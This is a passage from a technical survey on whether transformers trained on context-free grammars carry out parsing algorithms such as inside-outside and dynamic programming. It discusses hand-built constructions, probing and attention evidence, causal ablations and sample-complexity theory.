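| 20, projected to 15 | 15 | 71.3 | 55.5 |
| 20, projected to 10 | 10 | 65.3 | 57.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 60.3 | 59.6 |

The 15-head version scores 7.4 F1 points lower than the exact algorithm, a 9.4 percent drop, and its perplexity is 9.3 percent higher. (The paper's theorems give perplexity increases of 8.6 percent for 15 heads and 9.3 percent for 20, but its results show the reverse.) With ten heads, projecting 20 nonterminals works clearly better than keeping only ten.

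An F1 of 71.3 is far above that of a parser that makes every tree branch to the right, which scores below 40. But Zhao and colleagues also trained a small neural probe on the embeddings of three adjacent words, before any attention, and it reached 63.9 on the same part of the treebank. Short spans make up much of a tree, and the nearest words often show where they begin and end. The 15-head construction is only about seven points better than this probe, and the version with ten nonterminals is worse.

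The reductions don't lower the number of layers, so the 15-head network still needs 51 for a 25-word sentence. Zhao and colleagues know of no way to bring this close to BERT's 12, although they point out that GPT-3 has 96. For context-free grammars in general, some growth in depth with sentence length seems unavoidable. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth recognizes every context-free language. *Context-free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows that logarithmic growth is enough if a very large number of blank tokens is added to the input.

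### Why inside-outside gives the best masked prediction

Zhao and colleagues proved that the inside-outside algorithm is optimal for predicting masked tokens in text sampled from a PCFG. Masked training can therefore encourage a network to parse, which makes the construction more relevant to trained models.

Suppose first that we hide only the token at position i. The expected cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the true distribution over that token plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the network's prediction, so the best predictor outputs the true probability of each word given the visible tokens.

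To calculate that probability, put some word w in the gap and consider all the trees for the completed string. In each tree, exactly one nonterminal A sits directly above the gap. Cut the tree at A. The part below the cut is a single rule, A → w, and the part above it is one of the incomplete trees whose probabilities add up to β(A, i, i). Summing over all the trees gives

```
P(string with w in the gap) = Σ  β(A, i, i) × q(A → w)
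```

where the sum runs over all nonterminals. The outside values are the same for every w, so the algorithm has to run just once. Dividing by the total for all possible words turns the results into the probabilities that the network should output.

Zhao and colleagues divide by the sum of the outside values instead. This gives the same answer for their grammars, in which a nonterminal that produces words never produces anything else. In the "aaa" grammar, S can produce either "a" or S S, so their formula would give a hidden "a" a probability of 0.7, when it should be 1 because the grammar has no other word.

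Actual training hides many words at once, for example 15 percent of them. The proof handles this by adding the mask to the grammar as a new word. Each word-level nonterminal produces the mask with a probability of 15 percent, and the probabilities of its other words are multiplied by 0.85. Sentences with hidden words are then samples from the new grammar. The algorithm treats the masks as visible words when it computes the outside values, and the argument for a single gap still applies.

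### From "optimal" to "therefore learned"

Zhao and colleagues take this theorem to suggest that masked training leads networks to learn the algorithm, or at least the quantities it computes. The theorem alone does not support that inference, because it determines only what an optimal network outputs, and any procedure with the same outputs is equally optimal. A network could instead list every tree and add up the probabilities, fill in a chart for a different grammar that generates the same strings with the same probabilities, or, if the language is finite, use a sufficiently large lookup table. The theorem also does not address how a network learns. Gradient descent may favor one procedure over another because it is easier to reach in small steps, even if both end at the same loss.

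Moreover, trained networks rarely reach the optimum exactly, and near the optimum the choice of procedures is wider still. Zhao and colleagues trained networks of the RoBERTa type, a variant of BERT, on ten million sentences sampled from their English-like grammar. With twelve heads per layer, the networks reached these perplexities on new sentences:

| Layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 110.6 |
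| 3 | 105.8 |
| 6 | 104.6 |
| 12 | 106.7 |

The exact algorithm's 50.8 doesn't show how close these networks came to it, because that figure is for sentences with only one hidden word. All of the networks have far fewer than the 49 layers that the exact construction would use for 25 words. A one-layer network can gather information from other positions only once, so it cannot build long spans out of shorter ones step by step, yet its perplexity is within 6 percent of the best. Networks with similar perplexities can still differ a good deal in how much of the tree they encode. A linear probe recovers trees with a sentence F1 of 63.2 from the one-layer network and 71.3 from the twelve-layer one.

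An exact solution may still be possible with few layers. Parley trained six-layer networks that reach the lowest possible loss when predicting the last token of 27-token strings. A network that lengthened its spans by one token per layer would need 53 layers for such strings. But Parley's grammar has only three levels of rules, so a network could instead process all the spans of one level at once, in three steps up the tree and three down. That would still be the inside-outside algorithm, carried out in a different order. The number of layers in Zhao and colleagues' construction therefore results from their choice to proceed by span length, which suits grammars whose trees have no fixed depth.

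The proof also shows which internal quantities would be informative to find. An optimal masked prediction uses only the outside probabilities of single positions, so training does not directly require the network to represent the probability that, say, tokens 4 to 9 form a noun phrase. Finding such span probabilities in a trained network would therefore be better evidence of a chart-like computation than its predictions are. The evidence would still be incomplete because, as Zhao and colleagues concede, a network could use a quite different mechanism whose hidden states happen to contain the span probabilities.

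### Next-token prediction with grammars of bounded depth

The optimality proof assumes that the model has access to the tokens on both sides of the gap, and Zhao and colleagues left models like GPT to later work. In June 2026, *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* presented a construction for next-token models. The construction applies to layered grammars with d levels of rules.

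The construction treats each possible tree shape (a parse tree without its labels) separately. The shape determines the position of every constituent, so an attention head can use weights that depend only on position. For each shape, one head per layer collects the symbols of a constituent's children at the constituent's last token. A feed-forward network then looks up which nonterminal has a rule with those symbols on its right-hand side. Each layer handles one level of the tree, so d layers are enough to label every completed constituent.

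Further feed-forward layers work back down from the top, finding which symbols could come next at each level. In the paper's example, which has three levels of rules, a seven-token prefix reduces to one completed symbol just below the start symbol, one completed symbol on the level below that, and one leftover token. The rules allow only one symbol to follow on the upper of these two levels. That symbol leaves one possibility on the level below, which leaves two legal next tokens.

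This downward pass takes 5d + 7 layers, so the total depth is 6d + 7. For a grammar with six levels of rules, like cfg3f, that makes 43 layers. The construction that proceeds by span length would need 1,457 layers for a string of 729 tokens, the longest that such a grammar can generate. The difference is this large because string length can grow exponentially with the depth of the grammar.

The theorem guarantees only that the total probability of illegal next tokens can be made arbitrarily small. It places no condition on how the network divides the remaining probability among legal tokens, so prediction may not be optimal. The construction divides it badly because, before the final softmax, a token's score is a large constant multiplied by the number of shapes that allow it. If the constant makes a token allowed by one shape a thousand times more probable than an illegal one, it also makes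 a token allowed by five shapes a thousand times more probable than a token allowed by four, even if the grammar makes them equally likely. Such a network would almost always produce valid strings but could miss much of the language. An extra layer could cap the number of shapes at one, but all legal tokens would then be equally probable, which still doesn't match the grammar's distribution.

The theorem also requires all the rules of a nonterminal to have the same length. The grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print violates this condition because its symbol 8 rewrites to either 1 2 or 3 3 1. Giving each nonterminal a separate copy for each rule length fixes this, but a rule with three nonterminals on the right may then become eight rules.

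The number of tree shapes, c, contributes most to the network's size. Each transformer layer has c heads and c × d dimensions. If M is the largest number of rules on any level and B is the length of the longest right-hand side, each layer of the downward pass has up to 4cBM² neurons. In the Random Hierarchy Model, all strings have the same tree shape, so c is 1 and the network is small, but that model requires no parsing.

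If every nonterminal has rules of length two and three, the number of tree shapes grows from 1,872 at depth three to about 10⁸⁸ at depth six, the depth of the cfg3 grammars. Parley's grammar has 144 rules per level, so even at depth three the bound is 4 × 1,872 × 3 × 144², or about 466 million neurons per layer, not counting any repair for mixed rule lengths. The feed-forward layers of his six-layer networks had 2,048 neurons each, though they had to predict only the last token. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* acknowledges that the dependence on c makes the bound loose for realistic text such as the Penn Treebank.

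A chart avoids this growth because different trees share its entries. The bounded-depth construction loses that sharing between trees of different shapes, because it gives each shape its own heads and coordinates. Attention that depends only on position doesn't require this design. Allen-Zhu and Li's position-only network came close to the true distribution of cfg3f with far too few heads to give each shape its own.

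## Whether trained transformers carry out dynamic programming

A hand-built transformer that runs a parsing algorithm proves that suitable weights exist. Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether ordinary training finds such weights, and conclude that their trained GPT networks largely mimic dynamic programming. The evidence supports some readings of this conclusion, which range from weaker to stronger, much better than others.

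Take the digits 3 3 1 2 again, from the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print. They can begin with an 8 (3 3 1), or with a 9 (3 3) followed by an 8 (1 2). At the start of a string, the rules one level up decide between these readings:

```
10 → 8 9 9
11 → 8 8
12 → 8 8 9
12 → 9 8
```

An initial 8 must be followed by another 8 or a 9, and neither can begin with a 2. The fourth digit therefore rules out the first reading, and the four digits are a 12 made up of a 9 and an 8.

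For this string, the statement that a network does dynamic programming could mean any of four things:

- The hidden states contain the chart entries on the true tree, namely a 9 over tokens 1–2, an 8 over tokens 3–4 and a 12 over all four.
- The hidden states also contain entries for constituents that fit locally but don't belong to the tree, such as the 8 over tokens 1–3.
- Information moves between positions as a parser's recurrence requires. To build the 12 at position 4, the network retrieves the 9 from position 2.
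- The predictions depend on these steps, so that blocking the retrieval would make the network continue the string wrongly.

### Storage and retrieval

Allen-Zhu and Li divide dynamic programming into storage and a recurrence. Their chart entry DP(i, j, a) is true exactly when the symbol a can generate tokens i+1 to j. This is a recognizer's chart, which contains no probabilities.

The evidence for storage comes from the linear probes, which recover nonterminal ancestors and subtree ends from the hidden states. Two successive subtree ends on the same level give the start and end of a span, and the ancestor at the later one gives its symbol, which together make up a chart entry. The hidden states therefore hold the entries on the true tree, which Allen-Zhu and Li call the backbone. The probes also show where these entries are stored, because the ancestor can be read at the subtree end or right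 next to it.

The recurrence for a rule a → b c is

```
DP(k, i, b)  and  DP(i, j, c)   ⟹   DP(k, j, a)
```

In the example, k is 0, i is 2 and j is 4. The network stores the 9 near position 2 and both the 8 and the 12 near position 4. Only attention can carry the 9 from position 2 to position 4, so a network that performed this step would attend from one subtree end to the previous end on the same level.

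Checking a string is not enough for a generator, which also has to work out what may come next. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add a second program, in which DP₂(j, a) is true if the symbol a can follow the first j tokens. For a rule b → c a,

```
DP₂(i, b)  and  DP(i, j, c)   ⟹   DP₂(j, a)
```

Suppose a 10 ends at position i as the first part of a 14. The rule 14 → 10 12 allows a 12 to follow. If the next tokens form a 9 that ends at position j, then an 8 may come next, because 12 → 9 8. Working this out at position j requires reading from position i, where a larger constituent ended. A network that runs the second program should therefore attend between neighboring subtree ends on different levels. To match the grammar's probabilities as well, the network would have to compute how likely a symbol is to follow, instead of only whether it can. Allen-Zhu and Li expect this to require the same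 pattern of reads and don't examine the difference further.

They look for what all the possible dynamic programs have in common rather than try to identify which one a network runs, because there are too many. A parser can try the cuts of a span in any order and stop when it finds one that works. For a string of n tokens, they estimate that this choice alone makes the number of programs at least n! raised to a power that grows with n². There are also exponentially many ways to break three-symbol rules into two-symbol ones. Looking only for common features makes the hypothesis easier to support but harder to refute, since it doesn't specify the order of the steps or which entries the network computes and discards.

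Later papers have stated the finding more strongly than Allen-Zhu and Li did. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* describes the trained attention heads as executing a bottom-up parsing strategy. As formal support, it offers its own construction, which stores the same DP entries in its neurons. Parley equates the dynamic programming in these networks with the inside-outside algorithm. Allen-Zhu and Li only call their second program analogous to inside-outside, and they measured a tendency in the attention weights.

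### Measuring attention to subtree ends

Attention in these networks depends mostly on distance, with some heads concentrating on nearby tokens and others on distant ones. Raw weights would therefore favor anything that tends to lie at the right distance, including subtree ends. To correct for this, Allen-Zhu and Li computed the average weight for every layer, head and distance, and subtracted it:

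```
B(j → i) = A(j → i) − average of A over all pairs at distance j − i
```

A is the weight that position j puts on the earlier position i. If a head gives tokens twelve positions back an average weight of 0.02 and gives one of them 0.05, the excess B is 0.03.

They then averaged the excess over many strings. It is larger when i is a subtree end than when i is a token near a subtree end. It is larger still when j is also a subtree end, and moving either position by one token reduces it. Among pairs of subtree ends, the excess is largest for the most adjacent pairs and shrinks as more subtrees come between them. This holds for ends on the same level and on different levels, as the two programs require.

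Subtracting an average for distance does not remove other influences, such as the identity of the digit. In the printed grammar, about 31 percent of tokens are 3s if the symbols 7, 8 and 9 are equally common, but only one in nine of the constituents directly above the tokens ends in a 3. A head that did no parsing but gave 3s half the weight of other digits would therefore give subtree ends about 12 percent more weight than the average token at the same distance.

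Such a head could also produce the preference for adjacent ends. Suppose its average weight is 0.04 at a distance of three tokens and 0.01 at a distance of twelve. A 12 percent excess would be 0.0048 for the nearer end and 0.0012 for the farther one, a fourfold difference. Subtraction removes the average effect of distance, but distance still scales every other preference. Comparing subtree ends with other tokens that have the same digit and are at the same distance would remove both effects. Simply giving 3s less weight doesn't explain why the excess also depends on whether j is a subtree end, so that result is the most informative of the three.

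An attention weight is also an imperfect measure of what a head transfers, because the head's learned matrix may preserve or discard the nonterminal stored in a vector. A head can therefore give a position a large weight but transfer nothing that later layers use, or transfer decisive information from a position with a small weight.

### Networks that cannot choose where to look

Allen-Zhu and Li's own comparison networks provide a test of how much the attention pattern matters. In the position-only and uniform networks, the attention weights are the same for every string. Neither can direct its attention to a subtree end, because the ends fall in different places in different strings. The table gives the percentage of cfg3f tokens whose ancestor the full probe predicts correctly:

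| Level | Relative | Position-only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (nearest the tokens) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| 4 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| 2 (nearest the root) | 93.5 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

The uniform network does at least as well as the relative one on every level, much as it does on cfg3g. The probe results are therefore not evidence that a network's attention follows the parse tree.

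The uniform network predicts less accurately than the relative version, with 2.6 times its KL divergence on cfg3f. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that position-based attention alone is not enough and that attention that adapts to the string must improve prediction. The comparison doesn't show how it does so. Adaptive attention could retrieve constituents, or it could do something simpler, such as locate the marker where the current string began.

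Fixed attention doesn't rule out dynamic programming. The CKY algorithm visits the same cells in the same order for every string of a given length, and the bounded-depth construction labels every completed constituent with attention that depends only on position. The uniform network might be running a parser of this kind, with its feed-forward layers doing most of the computation. But a defender of the dynamic-programming account who argues this must also accept that dynamic programming doesn't require attention to subtree ends.

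This pattern of reads is also not unique to dynamic programming. A greedy parser that keeps its completed constituents on a stack would produce much the same pattern, because it also combines each new constituent with the one that ended just before it. The textbook chart parser is a worse match because it tries every split point, including those where no constituent of the true tree ends. A preference for true ends fits a parser that has already identified most of the boundaries, or one that weights each split point by its probability, as Zhao and colleagues' second construction does.

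Networks can solve the same task with different attention patterns, which limits what we can learn from any one pattern. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen et al., 2023) studies this problem in transformers that generate Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types. It characterizes the set of workable solutions to find the limits of myopic methods, which examine a network's components separately. Averaging attention weights head by head is one such method. Combining it with probes, as Allen-Zhu and Li do, provides more information, but the uniform network shows that the two measurements can disagree.

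### Constituents that turn out to be wrong

Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that a chart contains true entries that are not on the final tree. They argue that only the backbone is necessary, since its entries are enough to certify that a string is valid. That is correct for certification, because anyone given the tree and the string can check the tree one rule at a time, without a chart. But a parser needs dynamic programming because it has to find the tree, and in a locally ambiguous grammar it can't do so without considering constituents that later prove wrong.

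The probe labels come only from the true tree. In the string that begins 3 3 1 2, no label at position 3 records that an 8 could have ended there. A network that encoded this possibility in its hidden states could get the same probe score as one that never computed it.

The best argument that the networks keep track of competing parses comes from their predictions. After an initial 3 3 1, two parses are still possible. If the three digits are an 8, the next token must be a 1 or a 3. If they are a 9 followed by the start of an 8, the next token must be a 2. The correct probability of a 2 is therefore the probability of the second parse, roughly one in ten under the printed rules.

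Suppose the true probability of the 2 is one in ten, but a network that puts nearly all its weight on the likelier reading gives it one in a hundred. The KL divergence at this position would be about 0.14. The relative version's average KL divergence on cfg3f is 0.00043, so it could make an error of this size at no more than about one position in 330. A parser that settled on one reading too early would make such errors often, because cfg3f is full of local ambiguity. The network's predictions must therefore reflect the relative weight of competing readings at nearly all positions.

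This rules out a network that stores only one candidate tree at a time. But it does not establish that competing readings have separate chart entries, each with a start, an end and a symbol. A network could merge all readings that predict the same continuation, or store only their combined effect on the next few tokens and use the digits again when it needs more information. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter could run a chart parser on each string, label every position with all the nonterminals that could end there, and train the probe on those labels.

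### Span probabilities in masked models

Zhao and colleagues trained masked language models on sentences sampled from their English-like grammar. They then probed the models for parse trees and for the probabilities that the inside-outside algorithm assigns to spans, including spans from rival parses. They report that the probes recover approximate trees and that the models' hidden states carry information correlated with the span probabilities. They take this as a sign that masked training has an implicit bias toward the algorithm.

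The trees are the weaker part of this evidence. Even the exact algorithm, given the grammar's rules, scores a sentence F1 of only 78.8 on treebank sentences, because the spans it finds most probable are not always the ones that linguists marked. A probe's score should therefore be compared with that figure rather than with 100. The baseline is also high, since the linear probe scores 63.2 on the one-layer network and 71.3 on the twelve-layer network. Control tasks with random labels make it unlikely that the probe memorized words, but they can't distinguish parsing from good use of nearby words.

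Span probabilities are a better target because they are graded. A network that encoded a probability of one half for a span that belongs to only one of the two parses of "aaa" would have kept both parses.

A high correlation with these probabilities is not enough to establish this, however. Suppose that, of a hundred spans, eighty are never constituents, ten always are, and ten are constituents half the time. If a network encoded only whether each span belongs to the one tree that generated the sentence, its yes-or-no values would still have a correlation of about 0.90 with the true probabilities, because the ninety unambiguous spans dominate the calculation. A network that sums over trees would differ from this one only on the ambiguous spans, so the informative measure is how well a probe can rank those spans alone.

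Span length matters for a similar reason. Whether two adjacent words form a constituent often depends on the words themselves, which a network can combine in one step. For a ten-word span, a chart parser has to add up contributions from nine cuts, each computed from the results for shorter spans. Success on long spans is therefore much better evidence of a chart-like computation than success on short ones. A single score for all lengths would mostly reflect the most common lengths.

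The outcome is also relevant to which algorithm the network uses. Zhao and colleagues note that a network could parse with CKY instead, but that CKY has no explicit connection to masked prediction, whereas inside-outside minimizes the training loss. Their hypothesis is more specific than Allen-Zhu and Li's because it predicts a particular number for every span, which an experiment can show to be wrong.

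### From short spans to long ones

If a network fills in a chart, its layers should compute short constituents before long ones, because each long one depends on shorter ones. Zhou, Wang and Yang (2026), in *How Transformers Represent Hierarchies*, looked for this order in next-token models trained on strings from probabilistic context-free grammars. The trained models closely match the grammar's next-token probabilities, and probes of their hidden states find information that classical parsing algorithms use. This information appears in stages, with early layers accumulating local patterns and later layers combining them into a compact summary from which the network predicts the next token. Zhou and colleagues call this a local-to-global mechanism.

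They also construct a transformer that parses binary grammars, whose rules have two symbols on the right-hand side, using a number of layers that grows only logarithmically with the string's length. They report that the trained transformers closely match this construction in both their predictions and internal representations. This is a more demanding test than Allen-Zhu and Li's because it compares trained networks with one specific mechanism instead of the features common to all dynamic programs.

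The logarithm is easiest to understand for strings with a fixed, balanced tree. A string of 64 tokens then has six levels of binary rules, so a network that handled all the constituents of one level at once would finish the upward pass in six layers. Zhao and colleagues' construction, which lengthens its spans by one token per layer, would use 127 layers for both passes.

A fixed tree shape also allows a compact summary of a long prefix. In a balanced binary tree over eight tokens, the first six tokens form one completed constituent of four tokens and another of two. The constituent sizes are the powers of two in the binary expansion of the prefix's length (6 = 4 + 2), so a prefix of a 64-token string has at most six such constituents. A network can calculate the distribution of the next token from the inside probabilities of each nonterminal for these constituents, without any other information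 from the prefix.

According to Parley, Zhou and colleagues experimented only with trees of a fixed shape. The same restriction applies to the masked networks in *How transformers learn structured data*, whose predictions approach exact inference. With a fixed tree shape, a network may still have to weigh different symbols for a span, but it never has to choose between 3 3 1 and 3 3 as the first constituent, so it avoids most of the work that makes cfg3f hard.

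The restriction to fixed trees also matters for the theory, because a parser for grammars of variable shape has to consider many overlapping spans and needs workspace for them. In the logarithmic-depth result of Jerad and colleagues, blank tokens provide this workspace, and unambiguous grammars need fewer of them. A match between trained networks and a logarithmic construction on fixed trees is therefore good evidence that training can produce a level-by-level computation, but it doesn't show what training produces when the levels don't correspond to fixed positions. Parley has probed networks trained on trees of variable shape and found evidence of an inside pass followed by an outside pass.

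The order in which the layers encode structure is also not very specific to parsing, because any network that gathers information over gradually wider windows will encode local patterns first, whether or not it combines them by the grammar's rules. Finding this order therefore supports a chart-like computation mainly in combination with the detailed match to a construction, although its absence would be evidence against one.

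### Removing the information and watching the output

In their main text, Allen-Zhu and Li don't alter the hidden states or attention of a trained network, so their evidence for the causal claim is indirect. The uniform network shows what a network can learn without adaptive attention, but not whether a network trained with adaptive attention relies on it.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* reports the most instructive of the causal tests on simpler languages. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small next-token models, with two layers and one attention head per layer, on strings with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket, which a parser would keep at the top of a stack. The models do this with at least 98.2 percent accuracy on pairs ten or more positions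 apart.

Sharma and colleagues used probes to read the nesting depth and the distance between two tokens in the parse tree from these networks' hidden states. They read the position of the matching opening bracket directly from the attention weights. In the second layer, at least 98 percent of the attention from a closing bracket goes to its match, compared with about 1.3 percent if attention were spread evenly.

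They then removed each kind of information from the trained networks:

- Erasing the directions in the hidden states that encode depth caused no loss of accuracy on harder versions of the task, which have up to 40 types of bracket or 18 levels of nesting.
- Erasing a few directions that encode tree distance had almost no effect, while erasing the same number of random directions did substantial damage.
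- Blocking attention from the closing bracket to its match lowered accuracy by 97 percentage points on the harder versions. Blocking a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4 points.

Sharma and colleagues also located the step where the retrieval happens by running a network on a corrupted string and replacing its internal vectors at one stage with those from the intact string. The correct prediction returned every time they replaced the vectors just after the second layer's attention, but did not return when they replaced them before it.

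These results support the view that attention can carry out a parser's retrieval step and that the output can depend on it. They also confirm that a readable quantity may have no direct effect on the output, which is a reason for caution about the storage half of Allen-Zhu and Li's argument. However, when Sharma and colleagues changed the vectors that the second layer compares to compute its attention weights, they found that depth and distance help direct attention to the right bracket. Erasing a direction at one place in a network can therefore fail to reveal that the network uses the same information elsewhere. The ablation in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* has a similar limit, because the altered states reach only the final output step.

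Sharma and colleagues obtained similar results in a template-based version of English subject-verb agreement, with up to three distracting phrases between subject and verb. Blocking the attention link to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. It did not do so in the fourth, so that network had presumably learned another way to get the same answer, as one would expect from the work on myopic methods.

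Both tasks depend on retrieving a single token, and Sharma and colleagues caution that this may favor sparse attention in which one link is decisive. In cfg3f, a nonterminal near the root covers about a hundred tokens, and Allen-Zhu and Li's networks have twelve layers of twelve heads that can carry this information. The neighbors of a subtree end may also hold copies of its ancestors. Blocking one link could therefore have little effect even if the network parses. A causal test would have to block all the routes between two subtree ends, or rewrite the stored nonterminal at every position where a probe can find it.

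## How parsing computation forms during training

A transformer is trained only on tokens, so anything it encodes about a grammar's hidden symbols must come from patterns among those tokens. For random layered grammars, researchers can calculate how strong these patterns are and how many strings a learner needs to detect them, then check the calculations against training runs.

### Finding hidden symbols through correlations

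Suppose that a hidden symbol A rewrites to 1 2 or 3 1, and another, B, rewrites to 2 2 or 1 3. Strings have eight tokens, and the last token is a 3 in 60 percent of the strings with an A over tokens 5 and 6, but in only 20 percent of those with a B there. Because the rules are context-free, which pair A or B produces has no effect on the rest of the string. The last token is therefore a 3 in 60 percent of strings whether tokens 5 and 6 are 1 2 or 3 1, and in 20 percent whether they are 2 2 or 1 3. A learner that counts how often each pair occurs with each last token will find two groups of pairs, which correspond to A and B.

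The learner can now replace each pair with the label of its group. This turns the eight tokens into four symbols that follow the upper levels of the same grammar, so the learner can repeat the procedure on them. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) calculates how much data this would need for the Random Hierarchy Model, in which all strings have the same tree shape. The learner's task in that paper is to predict the last token of a string from all the others.

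Distant tokens are less informative because more random choices separate them. Let ℓ be the number of levels from two tokens up to their lowest common ancestor, v the number of symbols per level, m the number of rules per symbol and f the fraction of possible right-hand sides that are legal. In a sample of P strings, the typical size of the correlation and of the sampling noise are given by

```
correlation²  ≈  (1 − f) / (v³ × m^(2ℓ−1))

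noise²        ≈  1 / (v² × P)
```

The correlation becomes detectable when it exceeds the noise, at a sample size of about

```
P  ≈  v × m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − f)
```

Apart from the last factor, this counts the choices that determine the two tokens. There are v possible ancestors, each with m rules. Every further level multiplies the count by m² because each of the two branches adds a choice among m rules. For binary rules with v = 32 and m = 8, the thresholds for one, two and three levels are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million strings. When Cagnetta and Wyart trained three-layer transformers on samples of increasing size, the loss fell in steps at roughly the predicted thresholds.

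Using the hidden symbols greatly reduces the amount of data needed. A grammar with these settings and four levels generates about 10¹⁵ different strings, too many for a learner that must see each context before it can predict the next token. The correlation method needs about 90 million strings.

The method depends on correlations between tokens. If every combination of symbols is legal, the tokens are independent and the strings carry no information about the tree. Parley and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learning becomes practically impossible when the rules are tuned to cancel the relevant correlations. The theory therefore describes typical random grammars, but not necessarily every grammar with the same number of symbols and rules.

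### Watching the symbols appear

Cagnetta and Wyart tested whether networks form these groups by altering strings in two ways. They either replaced a hidden symbol with a random one and regenerated the tokens below it, or kept the symbol and redrew only the rule that expands it. Both alterations change the tokens, but a representation that encodes only the symbol should change under the first and stay the same under the second. Unlike probing, this test doesn't involve a trained classifier, which might compute part of the result itself.

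In convolutional networks, whose layers combine neighboring positions in a fixed pattern, representations became insensitive to redrawn rules at the same sample sizes where the loss fell. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) saw the same sequence in four-layer transformers without feed-forward steps. Each time the loss dropped, the last layer became sensitive to symbols one level higher, and then less sensitive to redrawn rules.

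Each additional level of the grammar multiplies the data a transformer needs by m², as in the formula above, but multiplies the data a convolutional network needs by only m. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so once it has learned to group the pairs closest to the last token, where the correlations are strongest, it can recognize those pairs everywhere. It can then correlate the last token with distant hidden symbols rather than with the tokens those symbols generate. Cagnetta and colleagues tested this explanation with networks that keep the local connections but have separate weights at each position. These networks matched the convolutional ones for the first two drops in the loss, then improved at the transformers' slower rate.

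The transformers in this comparison learned a vector for each absolute position. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such transformers also do worst on cfg3f, so attention based on relative distance might reduce the disadvantage.

Cagnetta and Wyart suspected that the link between sample size and usable context also holds for ordinary text. In Shakespeare's plays, correlations between characters decrease in proportion to distance to the power −1.4, which implies that doubling the usable context takes about seven times as much text. The losses of transformers with different context lengths levelled off at the training set sizes this predicts. This result supports the link between sample size and usable context, but it doesn't show that the networks learned anything like grammatical symbols.

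### Filtering the hierarchy

Networks usually see more data as they train longer, which makes it hard to tell why they learn nearby structure first. In *How transformers learn structured data*, Garnier-Brun and colleagues separated the two factors by training networks repeatedly on a fixed set of strings. The strings were 16 tokens long, used four symbols and were generated by four levels of binary rules.

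They also devised a way to remove the upper part of the hierarchy from the data. In a dataset filtered at depth k, the symbols k levels below the root depend on the root but are otherwise independent of each other. With k = 2, each block of four tokens keeps its internal structure, but the blocks are connected only through the root. With k = 4, single tokens are connected only through the root, and with k = 0 the data are unfiltered. Each version of the data has an exact prediction algorithm, belief propagation, which is what inside-outside reduces to when the tree shape is known.

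When a masked network was trained on unfiltered strings, its predictions came closest first to the algorithm for k = 4, then to those for k = 3, 2 and 1, and finally to the correct one. The dataset was fixed, so its sampling noise didn't change, and a growing sample can't explain this order. Gradient descent itself must pick up strong, short-range correlations before weak ones.

Filtering also makes it possible to test which computation a trained network performs. In a related task, networks were trained to name the root symbol of filtered strings, then tested on unfiltered ones. They were exactly as accurate as the algorithm for filtered strings, although a better algorithm exists for unfiltered ones. The networks had evidently learned to make the same assumptions about the data as that algorithm, and the same mistakes.

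Four layers were enough for these networks, one for each level of the tree, even though belief propagation goes up the tree and then down again. To show how this is possible, Garnier-Brun and colleagues constructed a transformer with one attention head per layer that handles both directions at once. It avoids a separate downward pass by storing more numbers per token, roughly the square of the number of symbols. They don't claim that trained networks use the same scheme, but it is compatible with the average attention maps, which show early layers combining neighbors and later layers combining larger blocks.

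### When the learner must also find the constituents

In the varying-tree model, which mixes rules of length two and three, the learner must also locate the constituents and handle local ambiguity. Parley and colleagues designed an algorithm that does both using only averages. It learns from strings, each labelled with the symbol at the top of its tree.

The algorithm first measures how each adjacent pair of tokens correlates with the top symbol, averaged over all positions. A pair d e always has the same parent when it is a complete constituent, but when it is part of a triple or crosses the boundary between two constituents, it occurs under many parents, whose contributions largely cancel. In a large vocabulary, legal pairs therefore correlate more strongly with the top symbol than other pairs do, and the algorithm can group them by parent as before.

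Triples require a correction for the pairs inside them. If d e is a legal pair, the sequence d e f appears whenever an f comes next, about once in v times. This gives d e f 1/v of the pair's correlation with the top symbol, about as much as a genuine triple has. The algorithm therefore subtracts the contributions of both d e and e f. If a clear correlation remains, d e f is a genuine triple, and the algorithm assigns it to the group of pairs whose correlations have the same pattern.

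After finding the rules for the lowest level, the algorithm applies them wherever they fit. It doesn't choose between competing parses where a string is locally ambiguous, so it produces false constituents along with true ones. The false constituents have hardly any systematic relation to the top symbol, so they barely affect the next level's averages over many strings. Parley and colleagues proved that the procedure recovers the rules as the vocabulary grows without limit.

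The hardest rules to learn are the three-symbol rules at the bottom of the tree. For L levels, m₂ binary and m₃ ternary rules per symbol, and equal chances of either type, the number of labelled strings needed is proportional to

```
8^(L−1) × v × m₃ × m₂^(L−1)
```

The powers of m₂ appear because the strongest signal comes from strings whose upper branchings are all binary, for which the grammar has fewer rules. With three levels, 16 symbols and f = 1/4, the formula gives about a million strings. This number grows as a power of string length, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

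Parley and colleagues conjectured that deep networks need data in the same proportion, and first tested this on convolutional networks. For f = 1/4 and three levels, the formula grows as v⁵, so doubling the vocabulary should multiply the data needed by 32. The learning curves for different vocabularies coincided when the researchers divided each sample size by the predicted one. In strongly ambiguous grammars (f = 0.6 or 0.8), the loss levelled off at the exact optimum.

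The comparison of transformers with other architectures covers only the least ambiguous case, f = 1/v, where the prediction grows as v². The transformers followed this prediction for two and three levels. But at f = 1/v each symbol has a single binary rule, so m₂ is 1 and one factor of the formula has no effect. The evidence that the theory holds under substantial local ambiguity therefore comes from convolutional networks. With three levels, a network with built-in filters for pairs and triples needed far less data than the transformer, and the convolutional network needed an amount between the two.

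### Four stages of last-token prediction

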